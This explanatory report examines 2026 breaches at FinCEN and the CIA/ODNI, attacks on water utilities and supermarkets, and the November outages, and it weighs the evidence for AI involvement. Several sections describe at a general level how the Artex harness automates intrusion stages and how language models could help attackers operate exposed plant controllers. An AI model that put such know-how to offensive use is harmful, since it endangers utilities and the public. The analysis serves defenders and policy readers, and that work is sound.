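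Neither Otto nor Greig reports when FinCEN told Congress about the breach. Federal law requires agencies to notify Congress of major incidents, and a Treasury bureau did so after an earlier hack of its email. The Treasury has not said publicly whether it considers the FinCEN breach major. The members who raised the breach on 1 December could have learned of it from the notice, which had been on the website for a week.

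Journalists broke the news of the other three breaches. FinCEN had a practical reason to disclose its own, because thousands of institutions depend on its services and would have wanted to know why some had stopped. An agency whose data is stolen from an internal system does not face that pressure. Publicly known breaches are therefore likely to be those that disrupt outside users or that somebody leaks, so their number is a poor guide to the total.

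Otto writes that the CIA and the director's office discovered their breach on 24 November, the day FinCEN announced its own. The Straits Times article says only that the agencies had discovered it recently, so the two breaches may simply have been reported on the same day. Otto adds that it is unclear whether the incidents are related.

### How strong is the evidence that AI was involved?

The claim that AI played a part in these breaches centres on a tool called Artex. A Chinese engineer released it publicly in July 2026 to help organisations test their own defences, and malicious hackers adapted it. Artex can work with any large language model and automates several stages of an intrusion, according to Greig. Security researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world. The FBI issued an advisory about it 11 days before the news of the intelligence breach, according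 to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. That puts the warning at about 13 November. Nobody has published the date the hackers got in, so it is impossible to tell whether the agencies had the warning in time to use it.

A statement from a named victim, or from an investigator who has examined the affected systems, is much stronger evidence of AI involvement than an inference from the speed or scale of an attack. That inference is in turn stronger evidence than a headline that mentions AI and a breach together. Even a victim's statement needs some caution, because an organisation may blame advanced AI to make its own failure look unavoidable.

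The evidence is strongest for the intelligence agencies' system, though it doesn't include a statement by a named investigator. On 24 November, The New York Times reported that some of its sources believed the hackers had used Artex. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), published the next day, notes that neither the CIA nor the director's office had confirmed this.

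Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) summarises a second New York Times report, published on 4 December, in which officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the intelligence system. Their confidence was about who the hackers were, not necessarily about the tool they used. Officials thought Artex was likely used in the FBI database breach. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) adds the Department of Agriculture as a probable victim.

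Articles about the report have tended to drop these qualifications. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the hackers as suspected in its text but not in its headline. The headline of Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) also presents as fact what was reported only as probable. All of these articles rely on the same New York Times reporting, so they count as one source.

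The argument that China was responsible is also weak where it relies on the use of Artex, which two of the newspaper's sources counted in November among the early signs pointing to China. Anyone could download the tool, and its developer's nationality is little evidence of who used it four months later. An Atlantic Council fellow told Constantin's outlet that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools, which makes the theory plausible but does not tie them to these systems. Officials may have grown more confident by December because of better evidence that they have not released.

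The FinCEN breach at the Treasury is one of the cases in which the published evidence does not show that AI played a role. Greig reports the alleged use of Artex only in connection with the intelligence breach, and the Treasury is not on IANS's list. Bracken's article on the 1 December hearing opens by saying that AI-powered attacks have "hit especially close to home" and links to FinCEN's notice, but the passages that Otto and Greig quote from the notice do not mention AI.

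### Telling an AI-run intrusion from a skilled human one

People look first at speed when judging whether an attacker used AI. According to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, AI lets attackers move much faster from their first foothold to other machines and then to doing damage, even when each technique they use looks familiar. The techniques alone may therefore not show whether a person or a model chose them.

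A fast attack doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Palo Alto Networks (2025) told Congress that in one in five cases in 2024, when AI agents were less capable than they are now, attackers stole data in under an hour. Experienced criminals use prepared scripts, which can run thousands of commands faster than any person could type them.

A better sign of an AI agent is speed combined with adaptation. A script does the same thing every time and tends to fail when something unexpected happens, while a person can adapt but needs time to read and think. If an intruder responds sensibly to each new obstacle within seconds, on many machines at once and for hours without a break, an AI agent is the more likely explanation. Investigators need detailed logs to see this pattern, and a capable intruder may delete them.

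Traces of a known tool are more direct evidence. ThreatRoundup refers to a free set of rules for detecting Artex by its behaviour and to a Microsoft analysis of how Artex breaks into cloud services. The officials who named Artex may have recognised it this way, but they have not said so. Finding the tool would establish that AI took part, but not how much of the work it did.

The company that runs an AI model can sometimes tell how much of an attack the model carried out. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that a state-sponsored group had automated 80% to 90% of an earlier espionage campaign and kept people for the critical decisions, according to MeriTalk's *AI, quantum speed up cyber threats, experts warn*. Anthropic could make that estimate because the attackers had used its model. Graham added that such attacks still needed human guidance and could contain errors. Since Artex works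 with any language model, a hacker could pair it with one downloaded to a private computer, and no company would have a record of what the model did.

Investigators can also find AI's contribution in the attack code itself. In June, Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that criminals had used an AI model to help find a previously unknown vulnerability and turn it into a working attack. They planned to attack many targets, but Google helped the software's maker fix the flaw first. This evidence is much stronger than any the government has released about its own breaches, because a named investigator identified what AI had contributed.

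Google also told the committee that attackers do not need the most advanced models. A less capable model can find vulnerabilities if the attacker connects it to a harness, software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Artex appears to be a harness. If officials are right about its use, the safeguards on frontier models that Morgan Plummer requested at the 2 December hearing might not have prevented these breaches.

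The evidence that would settle the matter is not public. For the intelligence breach, ThreatRoundup found no published route of entry, no identified vulnerability and no technical traces that other organisations could search for. FinCEN has not released these details either. The agencies may have good reasons for silence during an investigation, since publishing the traces would show the intruder what to change. But without the traces, other organisations with similar systems cannot check whether the same intruder has breached theirs.

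### What the regulators told the House

The four officials who appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December supervise most of the country's banks and credit unions, and their agencies hold confidential information about these institutions. Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, raised the public's growing worry about cyberattacks and the possibility that other sensitive government databases might be attacked next.

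Jonathan Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and, like FinCEN, is part of the Treasury. Bracken reports that Gould presented this as an advantage because the OCC can draw on the department's cybersecurity resources. The OCC had also hired a new chief information security officer and a technology chief from the banking industry, and was taking a "critical eye" to its public-facing websites. Gould's answer was the most specific of the four, but the breach of FinCEN a week earlier makes access to the department's resources less reassuring. It is unknown whether FinCEN relied on the same departmental defences, or whether they failed.

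Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the central bank "vigilant". Much of the answer was about how banks use AI to find and patch their own vulnerabilities. Bowman said of the Fed's own systems that staff spend a lot of time with banks and other agencies keeping up with the latest threats.

John Crews of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) said that the agency's security audits had "gone well" and that its proposed 2027 budget included substantial new spending on cybersecurity. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, said the agency was "very focused" on the changing threats and protecting its systems.

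According to Bracken, none of the four said whether intruders had entered their systems that year, how quickly their staff would notice one, or whether they had searched for signs of Artex. Crews's audits come closest to evidence, but audits usually check whether an agency has the required protections in place. An agency can pass one and still miss an intruder. A public hearing is a poor place to discuss weaknesses in detail, so the vague testimony does not show that the agencies are badly protected, but it gives Congress little basis for judging whether they are.

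Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, had already questioned in an opening statement whether the administration's regulators took the threat seriously. According to Bracken, Waters said that FinCEN, whose job is to catch financial criminals, had become the victim of one, and cited a rollback of guardrails among other factors. Waters promised that in January Congress would stop turning "a blind eye to cyber threats". Waters assumed that the intruder was a criminal, but FinCEN has not said who it was, and the intruder could as easily have been working for a foreign government. People outside the investigation cannot test the complaint about guardrails until the Treasury explains how the intruder got in.

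## Attacks on companies and infrastructure

In late July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported cyberattacks to the FBI. One attack interfered with a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of around 1,800 people, and threatened the water supply. The city's own public works crews dealt with the attack. By contrast, when FinCEN announced its breach four months later, the FBI and CISA were helping it by the following day.

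The mayor, Nate George, said the crews isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes, according to Noyes (2026) in *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*. Noyes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote the opinion article to argue for more help for utilities. The article gives no cost for the attack and does not report that any household lost water.

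It also does not explain how the city discovered the attack. Staff at a treatment plant would easily notice a pump that stopped or malfunctioned, so they may have noticed the fault before anyone suspected an intruder. In that case, the 90 minutes would be the repair time, and the attacker might have had access to the controls for months beforehand.

Isolating the system before restoring it made sense, because an attacker who is still connected can undo repairs. The restoration worked because Braham had a usable copy of whatever the attacker had changed. Without one, the city would have had to rebuild the settings from memory or paper records, or wait for a contractor. But a backup also restores the old weaknesses, so if the city reconnected the equipment with the same password and exposure, the attacker could return the same way.

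The public learned of the attack quickly. The New York Times had reported George's account by 30 July, and the FBI published an alert to other utilities.

### The computers that run the pumps

Information technology (IT) stores and moves information, such as email, payroll and customers' bills. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, boilers and refrigerators. In a water plant, programmable logic controllers run much of this equipment. They are small, rugged computers wired to sensors and motors. A controller reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs many times a second. For example, it may start a pump when the water in a tank falls below a certain level and stop it when the water reaches a higher level. Operators monitor the plant on a screen, which in a small town may be a laptop several miles away.

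An attacker who can send commands to a controller may be able to stop the pump, change the levels or replace the program. Many older controllers obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, because their designers assumed that only people inside the plant could reach them.

OT is harder to patch than an office network. Installing a patch often means restarting the controller, which is hard to schedule at a plant that supplies water day and night. A small utility may have no spare controller to test the patch on. Controllers can stay in service for 15 or 20 years, and the manufacturer may stop issuing patches long before then. A bad patch could also do more harm than on an office computer, such as overflowing a tank or interrupting the disinfection of drinking water. An operator can therefore have good reasons to leave a known flaw in place and restrict access to the controller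 instead.

That approach fails if anyone on the internet can reach the controller. According to its title, the FBI's alert concerned attackers who targeted internet-facing controllers at water and wastewater utilities and disrupted their operations. Noyes does not describe the attacker's route into Braham's plant, but if it fits the FBI's pattern, the attacker could reach the pump's controller directly, without first breaking into the city's office computers. In that case, taking the controller off the internet would have done more good than patching.

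Alpena Township, Michigan, had a milder version of the same problem. An attack on 27 July cut off remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, but both services continued, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). The township later restored the monitoring, but it remained unclear how the attacker got in and whether the township's older modems were secure. Losing remote monitoring is less serious than losing control of the equipment, as long as the equipment keeps working and someone can check it in person.

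### Attacks that start in the office or at a supplier

If a controller is not directly exposed, an attacker usually has to reach it through other computers. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It spread among ordinary Windows computers until it found those that engineers used to program controllers. It then changed the controllers' instructions while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Fully Operational* (2026) records a 2025 hearing on Stuxnet.

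Most attackers can use simpler methods. They enter an office network with a stolen password or through a flaw in an edge device, such as a firewall or remote-access gateway, that connects the network to the internet. They then look for a computer connected to both the office and the plant. Engineers often need such a computer to collect readings or make repairs from home, so the two networks are completely separate less often than they appear to be in diagrams.

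*Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 11% in the third quarter, and points to flaws in edge devices as a cause. Mooney works for Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment. The figure can include only known attacks.

An attacker can also disrupt a utility without interfering with its machinery. *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (Topping, 2026) describes an intrusion that disrupted an electric cooperative's billing and telephones. A cooperative that cannot answer its telephones may be slow to learn of a fallen power line. INC Ransom, a criminal group, said it had stolen data, and it threatened further disruption.

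In another case that October, a suspected attack on CUSI, a supplier shared by several utilities, made it hard for customers to pay their bills. Utilities in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado reported problems, and some customers paid by cash or cheque, according to *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* (Topping, 2026). Better security at the utilities themselves would not have prevented the disruption, and they could do little to speed up the repair. Recovery times varied with the customer and the payment method.

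In the largest of these cases, an attack in October disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Bosch, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*). By early November, similar attacks had struck supermarkets across Europe overnight, as the security company Dataminr reports in *Expanded Refrigeration Control System Attacks* (2026). The American government also took the danger seriously, according to iTnews' *US warns of 'ongoing cyber threat' to industrial refrigeration systems*. It is more plausible that the French shops shared a control product or a service for managing refrigerators remotely, so that one weakness exposed them all, than that anyone broke into 700 shops one by one.

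Refrigerators also have to be restored sooner than billing systems. A customer can pay a late bill next week, but a shop has to throw away food that has been warm for too long. An attack on OT can therefore do lasting damage within hours, even if the victim recovers all its data.

### Who attacked the water utilities?

Unnamed US officials thought Iran-backed groups were the likely attackers, according to press reports that Noyes cites. They cautioned that their findings were preliminary and that someone might be impersonating Iran to raise tensions. President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible.

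The case for suspecting Iran rests mainly on precedent. In April, three months before the attacks, CISA warned that Iranian-backed groups were targeting American infrastructure, including water systems. In 2023, hackers whom US agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards got into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, as part of a campaign against internet-exposed devices that often still had their factory passwords. The July attacks look similar, but such a simple method is easy to copy, and anyone impersonating Iran would probably choose it. The officials may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or servers known to belong to an Iranian group, but the reports that Noyes summarises do not include any. Trump's denial came with no more support than the accusation.

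INC Ransom claimed responsibility for the Colorado attack, but criminal groups have a motive to exaggerate what they did. A threat to publish stolen data works only if the victim believes the group has the data. The claim is therefore fairly good evidence that INC Ransom took part, but weaker evidence of how much it stole.

Some attackers try to avoid notice. In January, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that two campaigns the US government attributes to China, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, were targeting operational technology and infrastructure networks as well as stealing data. The attackers' aim, it said, was to gain access before a crisis, when the threat of disruption could delay or deter American decisions. Leiserson (2026) made a similar argument in September in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations*, writing that attacks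 on water, hospitals and energy had revealed fragile systems and that attackers were positioning themselves to use their access later. The article appeared on a site run by Claroty, which sells protection for industrial and medical equipment, but the concern is not limited to companies with something to sell.

An intruder of this kind would not tamper with Braham's pump. The utilities that reported attacks in July had all seen something go wrong, and others may have intruders that nobody has noticed.

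Blaming a foreign state for an attack can also affect who pays for the damage, so a town should probably check its insurance policy first. In 2017, malware spread through companies around the world, and the US government later attributed it to Russia. Merck, a drug maker, put its losses at $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers, according to a summary on the site that published Leiserson's article.

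### What AI contributed

Noyes does not mention AI in connection with Braham or the other water utilities. Published accounts of the attacks in Alpena and Colorado and those on CUSI and the supermarkets do not establish a role for AI either, so all of these incidents belong in the "no role shown" group.

Some commentators go further. The summary of *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, an October 2026 CyberScoop article by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, describes foreign adversaries and advanced AI tools as exploiting widespread vulnerabilities in water systems. This is a reasonable warning about where things are heading, but nobody has published evidence that it describes the July attacks. Finding a controller on the internet did not require AI in 2026 or for many years before, because ordinary search services scan for such devices and list them.

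Once attackers have found a controller, AI could help them operate it. They have to identify its make, find the manual, try the factory password, learn the command language and guess which output runs the pump, which might take days for someone who has never seen a water plant. A language model can read the manual in seconds and suggest the commands, and an agent can move on to the next controller if the first attempt fails.

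The time AI saves attackers matters most for small operators, which have had some protection because attacking them took more work than it was worth. Suppose a skilled criminal needs two days to learn a plant's controls, and a city of 1,800 people could pay only a small ransom. The criminal would do better to attack a hospital chain. If AI cuts the two days to ten minutes, the city becomes worth attacking even for a small ransom, and so do hundreds like it.

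The July attacks suggest that this argument has limits. Attackers reached utilities in at least seven states, including one in a very small city, and nobody has shown that they needed AI. A government that wants to cause alarm isn't seeking a ransom, so the city's size would not have deterred it. Most attackers also still had easier ways to break in than using AI to develop an attack. When Google testified to the House Homeland Security Committee in June, the AI-developed attack it had helped to stop was the only confirmed case of its kind.

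AI can also help defenders. Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, argues on the same Claroty site that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI, does more to level the field between attackers and defenders than people realise. That may be right for a large software company, which has engineers to fix what the AI finds. The argument is less persuasive for a water plant with a 15-year-old controller, because the plant's staff may already know about the flaw and have no safe way to remove it. Finding or fixing the weakness in the FBI's alert, a controller that anyone can reach, doesn't require a frontier model, but somebody has to know that the controller is there and have time to deal with it.

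Using AI agents to attack machinery carries a further danger because the agents still make mistakes, though Logan Graham of Anthropic expected these to diminish, according to MeriTalk. In an office network, an agent may trip an alarm or copy the wrong files by mistake, but in a treatment plant it could damage a pump or contaminate the water, even if the attacker only wanted a ransom.

### Operators without security staff

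The United States has roughly 50,000 small water systems, and most have no dedicated IT staff, according to Noyes. The same person is often responsible for a small system's security and for repairing its pipes. Even if one half-time technician could look after ten systems, the country would need the equivalent of 2,500 full-time technicians who understood both computers and water treatment.

Two projects at Leiserson's centre concern operators in this position. The Fragile Foundations Sprint covers AI-driven disruption at "cyber-poor" operators, and UnDisruptable27 is about making communities' essential services more resilient. The term "cyber-poor" is useful because it separates an operator's importance from its means. A bank and a rural water plant may both be vital to their customers, but only the bank can afford staff to monitor its network overnight.

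Witnesses at a June hearing said that AI had made sophisticated attacks easier and called for better "basic cyber hygiene" at the state and local level, according to a House Homeland Security Committee summary (2026). At a water plant, this would mean taking controllers off the open internet, replacing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, and keeping a tested backup that an intruder cannot reach. These measures would probably stop many attacks of the kind the FBI described, whether or not the attacker used AI.

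None of this requires expensive equipment, but it takes several days of work by someone who knows which changes are safe, and a small operator doesn't have that person. Telling the operator to improve its security hygiene is sound advice, but it doesn't identify who will do the work.

At the 2 December hearing, Leiserson said the government should lead the strengthening of safeguards, but Nancy Mace suggested that private organisations might need to, as White reports. One private project, DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems and is seeking charitable grants to cover the cost, according to Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*. Its founder has good reason to promote the private approach, but still said that the federal government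 would ultimately have to step in.

Federal support is unsteady. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program has lapsed once and now depends on year-to-year extensions, and CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce. Noyes wants Congress to make the programme permanent and reserve a large share of its funding for water systems. State governors could also put the National Guard's cyber teams on standing duty and set up a mutual-aid agreement among utilities, like the one power companies use after hurricanes. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky propose stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

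Regulation is more contentious. Electric utilities must meet binding federal security standards or face fines. Water utilities have no equivalent standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency lacks the authority to impose them. Noyes proposes a narrow rule requiring every water system above a modest size to show in a yearly drill that it could run by hand for 72 hours.

The proposal works against any cause of failure, from a foreign attacker to a faulty patch, and does not require a small town to predict which flaw AI will find next. Noyes weakens the case by using Braham's 90 minutes as the benchmark. Braham's crews restored a backup and restarted the plant, which is different from running it without computers for three days, so the city might still fail the proposed drill. A drill would also take time from the few employees who are supposed to be changing the passwords.

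*Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms, but Congress faces hurdles* (St. George, 2026) reports that local leaders urged Congress in August to act before a worse attack cut off drinking water, but that legislation faced hurdles. In October, Dave Hinchman of the GAO discussed the water attacks and the difficulty of reconciling different cybersecurity regulations, according to the summary of Federal News Network's *Agencies, critical infrastructure balance evolving cybersecurity risks* (2026). Conflicting rules are especially hard on operators that have no staff to read them.

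Congress will return to the subject on 10 December, when the House Homeland Security Committee holds *Not If, But When*, a hearing on frontier AI and the country's readiness for a major incident. The witness list includes the chief executive of Dragos and the head of a coalition for operational technology security, but no one who runs a water plant.

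## The technology outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of computer failures interrupted email around the world, grounded flights across the United States, delayed bank payments and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications. Apple customers also reported problems. The unidentified outage in Leiserson's testimony may or may not have been one of these.

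Some politicians and journalists suspected that an attack had caused the outages, and others thought that AI systems had broken something. A third group argued that organisations were damaging their own services by hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. Each explanation needs different evidence and calls for a different response from Congress.

### Microsoft 365

The Microsoft outage began on Thursday 12 November, during peak US business hours (Price, 2026, *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage*). It affected Outlook email, the Teams meeting service and the AI assistant Copilot. Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, reports that the outage lasted 24 hours, with some effects continuing through the weekend.

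Microsoft sent its customers a preliminary report on 15 November. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the fault to the company's gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the right service. In July, Microsoft had installed a defective update on them. Under heavy load, too many tasks inside Windows competed for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. This exhausted the servers' processors and memory.

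The defect was worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores and can run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the update mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Two fairly ordinary events then exposed the defect. On 11 November, an unrelated problem took almost 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16% more work. The next day, Teams switched its traffic to the gateway that also handled email. Microsoft says it had enough spare capacity to cover the lost servers and that the extra Teams traffic was not especially unusual, but the combined load was too much for the defective code.

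When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours the failure had spread across the fleet, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If demand had stayed the same, each surviving server would have had to handle at least five times its usual load.

Restarting the servers did not help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft's automatic recovery system was not built for a failure that broad. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said that the company's usual tools for undoing a bad update could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier Windows code and applied it to one group of servers at a time. The repair took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email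 Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), and accounted for most of the outage.

Microsoft gave the most complete explanation for any of the November failures, but it did not say whether the July update closed a security flaw. Slashdot called the update a "fix" in its headline, but programmers use that word for all repairs, not only security ones.

### The nationwide ground stop

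The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the FAA's explanation that a flood of data hit the network carrying radar readings and radio calls between its sites. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern web server could easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but it destabilised old air traffic control equipment. The flood disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the instability spread to several of the facilities that handle aircraft near airports.

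About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. Military, police and life-saving flights continued. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes the halt as a precaution, which fits because controllers had enough working equipment to manage the aircraft already flying, and the agency chose not to add more traffic.

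Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them on major airlines. The total overstates the effect of the ground stop, since some of those flights would have been cancelled anyway.

Investigators found excess network traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the company that operates the network for the FAA, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

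A broadcast is a message sent to every device on part of a network. If devices keep repeating broadcasts to one another, the traffic can multiply until some devices fail. The FAA has not said that this happened, but its remedy suggests that engineers suspected something like this.

Officials' accounts of the cause do not match exactly. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026), published the day after the ground stop, reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. In CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), unnamed sources said that a network update caused a reboot and then a crash. Matishak reports that the FAA had traced the problem to a single router in Arkansas. That does not explain the traffic at Amarillo, and the FAA said in its statement that it and L3Harris were still looking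 for the root cause.

The agency also had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. In its statement, it blamed the old network, said its modernisation programme was not at fault, pointed out that L3Harris operates the network, and argued for replacing ageing infrastructure, which Duffy was asking Congress to fund. The old equipment clearly handled the flood badly, but if the new router at El Dorado started it, then replacing old equipment helped cause the failure too.

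### JPMorgan Chase and Apple

On Monday 16 November, thousands of people had trouble using their accounts at several large American banks. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "technical issue", said it was not a cyberattack and gave no further cause. The problems centred on Chase's customers and on people at other banks who were trying to exchange money with them, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026).

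Zelle, a service for sending money between banks within moments, shows how the trouble spread. Its operator said that the Zelle network was working fully but that a problem at the banks might be delaying some payments. U.S. Bank also said that its own systems were not directly affected, although its customers might wait longer for transfers to or from other institutions. A customer whose bank was working normally could therefore see a payment fail and reasonably conclude that the bank was down.

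That confusion reached the press. Tangermann (2026) writes in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that almost every major bank in the country was struggling with outages. But Bussewitz and Sweet found that Bank of America and Citigroup had no service problems that day. A failure at one very large bank fits the evidence better than an industry-wide failure.

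Chase told customers they could still access their accounts and money. Customers reported trouble with both and with completing transactions (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*). The bank resolved the problem within hours.

The reported Apple outage on Tuesday 17 November is the least certain of the five. The evidence is mainly complaints that users sent to Downdetector, a website that counts reports of failing services. Complaints about Apple Pay jumped shortly before noon, and those about Apple Support, mostly about logins, passed 2,000 by 12:30 p.m. Eastern time. Complaints about iCloud, Apple's online storage service, rose at about the same time. *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) reports these figures but gives neither an official cause nor the time when service returned to normal.

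Two thousand complaints is a small number for a company with as many customers as Apple. People who have read about outages for five days may also be quicker to report a slow login. Gmail drew around 1,000 complaints that afternoon, and Marriott customers had trouble with the hotel company's app and website. Some of these services probably had faults, but complaint counts cannot show how serious the faults were or whether they had anything in common.

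### The NSA's classified network

On the same Tuesday, NSA staff had trouble using NSA Net, the internal network where they share classified information. The NSA said it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". It said some internal systems were affected but its critical work continued.

News reports disagree about how bad the failure was. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) describes the network as offline, but one of Matishak's sources said it was still providing intermittent service. The agency's word, "degradation", is closer to the second account. Both accounts may come from honest witnesses, since anyone who tried to log in during an interruption would have found the network down.

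The NSA staggered its employees' arrival at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to spread out the load from the tens of thousands of people who normally sign in there each morning. Microsoft's engineers had faced a similar problem five days earlier, when queued traffic crashed each server they restarted. In both cases, service had to return gradually because all the users reconnecting at once could have caused a second failure. The NSA's backup centres elsewhere in the country were expected to keep collecting intelligence in the meantime.

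Another of Matishak's sources said that NSA Net had been unstable for weeks. If so, Tuesday's maintenance cannot fully explain the disruption. It may have made an existing fault worse, or engineers may have been trying to repair that fault when the service failed. The NSA has not said what the maintenance involved or how long the disruption lasted.

The agency had caused outages in its own systems before, without AI, an attacker or a sudden flood of patches. When its public website went down in 2013, hackers claimed responsibility, but officials blamed a scheduled update. In 2000, a software anomaly and infrastructure problems shut down its computers for three days, and the repair reportedly cost $1.5 million.

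### Was there an attack?

Three senior officials addressed the outages before the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary; and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. They said repeatedly that there was no evidence linking the outages to malicious cyberattacks, according to Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. They also saw no sign that foreign adversaries were exploiting the time organisations needed to install patches.

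The evidence behind these assurances is stronger for some outages than others. Microsoft identified a defect, explained how it spread and restored service by removing it. An attacker could have sent the extra traffic, but Microsoft traced the traffic to a switch within its own system. Chase's denial included no explanation that an outsider could check. The public evidence on the NSA outage consists of the agency's statement and the word of unnamed people who did not believe an attack was responsible.

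The ground stop gave more cause for suspicion, because some attackers also disable networks with a flood of connection attempts. However, the FAA found the traffic at two of its own sites, and blocking those sites ended the flood. A misconfigured router would explain this well, but so would a router under an intruder's control, so it was sensible to involve the FBI. Matishak reports that the bureau's cyber teams were giving technical help to the FAA, the Transportation Department and L3Harris four days after the outage, though this does not mean that the FBI had found an intruder.

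Skinner and Miller report that on the Monday of that week, hackers planted malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations, potentially exposing visitors' personal and financial details. Nothing links this attack to the outages, and the timing alone is poor evidence of a link because attacks are so frequent that almost any outage will happen within a few days of one.

Clayton told the committee that the incidents were unrelated to one another. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, replied that they were "not coincidences". Both statements could be true, because each outage could have had its own immediate cause while a general increase in hurried changes made all of them more likely. One week of outages is not enough to test that idea, which would require comparing the number of serious outages over several years with the number of changes that organisations made.

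### Did AI systems break anything?

The best-known source for this claim is Mullin, who made it on Fox News on 16 November. Mullin cited "one guy in the tech industry", who blamed AI and said that other software was not designed to work as fast. Mullin described the result as a "ripple effect".

This is a secondhand opinion from one unnamed person, and what they meant is unclear. They may have meant that AI agents sent more requests than older systems could handle, or that AI produced software changes faster than people could check them. The remark might even have been a loose version of the argument about patching, which the administration's witnesses cited when Mullin appeared before the House committee two days later.

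Tangermann raises the more specific possibility that AI-written code often contains errors that people overlook. That could apply to Microsoft's July update, whose defect got past the company's tests. But human programmers have been making mistakes with locks for decades, so the type of error doesn't show whether a person or an AI made it. Microsoft and the FAA say that AI had nothing to do with their outages. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in saying this, but it could answer the question by publishing its records of who or what wrote the code. The FAA has separately said that SMART, its new system for combining data, does not feed the air traffic control system and was unrelated to the ground stop.

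On present evidence, the claim that AI systems directly caused any of these outages is a guess.

### The rush to patch

The third explanation has better support. It starts from the premise that AI can examine far more code than human researchers can, and finds flaws in old software that went unnoticed for years. Each discovery means another patch for organisations to test and install.

The time available for testing does not grow with the number of patches. Suppose a bank's technicians can spend 200 hours a month testing patches. If 100 patches arrive, each gets two hours. If AI raises the number to 400, each gets half an hour, unless the bank hires more testers or leaves some flaws open for longer. Half an hour may be enough to confirm that a program starts, but not to find out how it behaves on the busiest day of the month when another system has just failed. As a result, a change that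 worked in testing eventually breaks something in the live system.

AI can also write and run tests, which should relieve some of this pressure, but the test system has to resemble the real one. Microsoft had tested its July update under load on the wrong machines, and faster testing on those machines would have produced the same wrong result.

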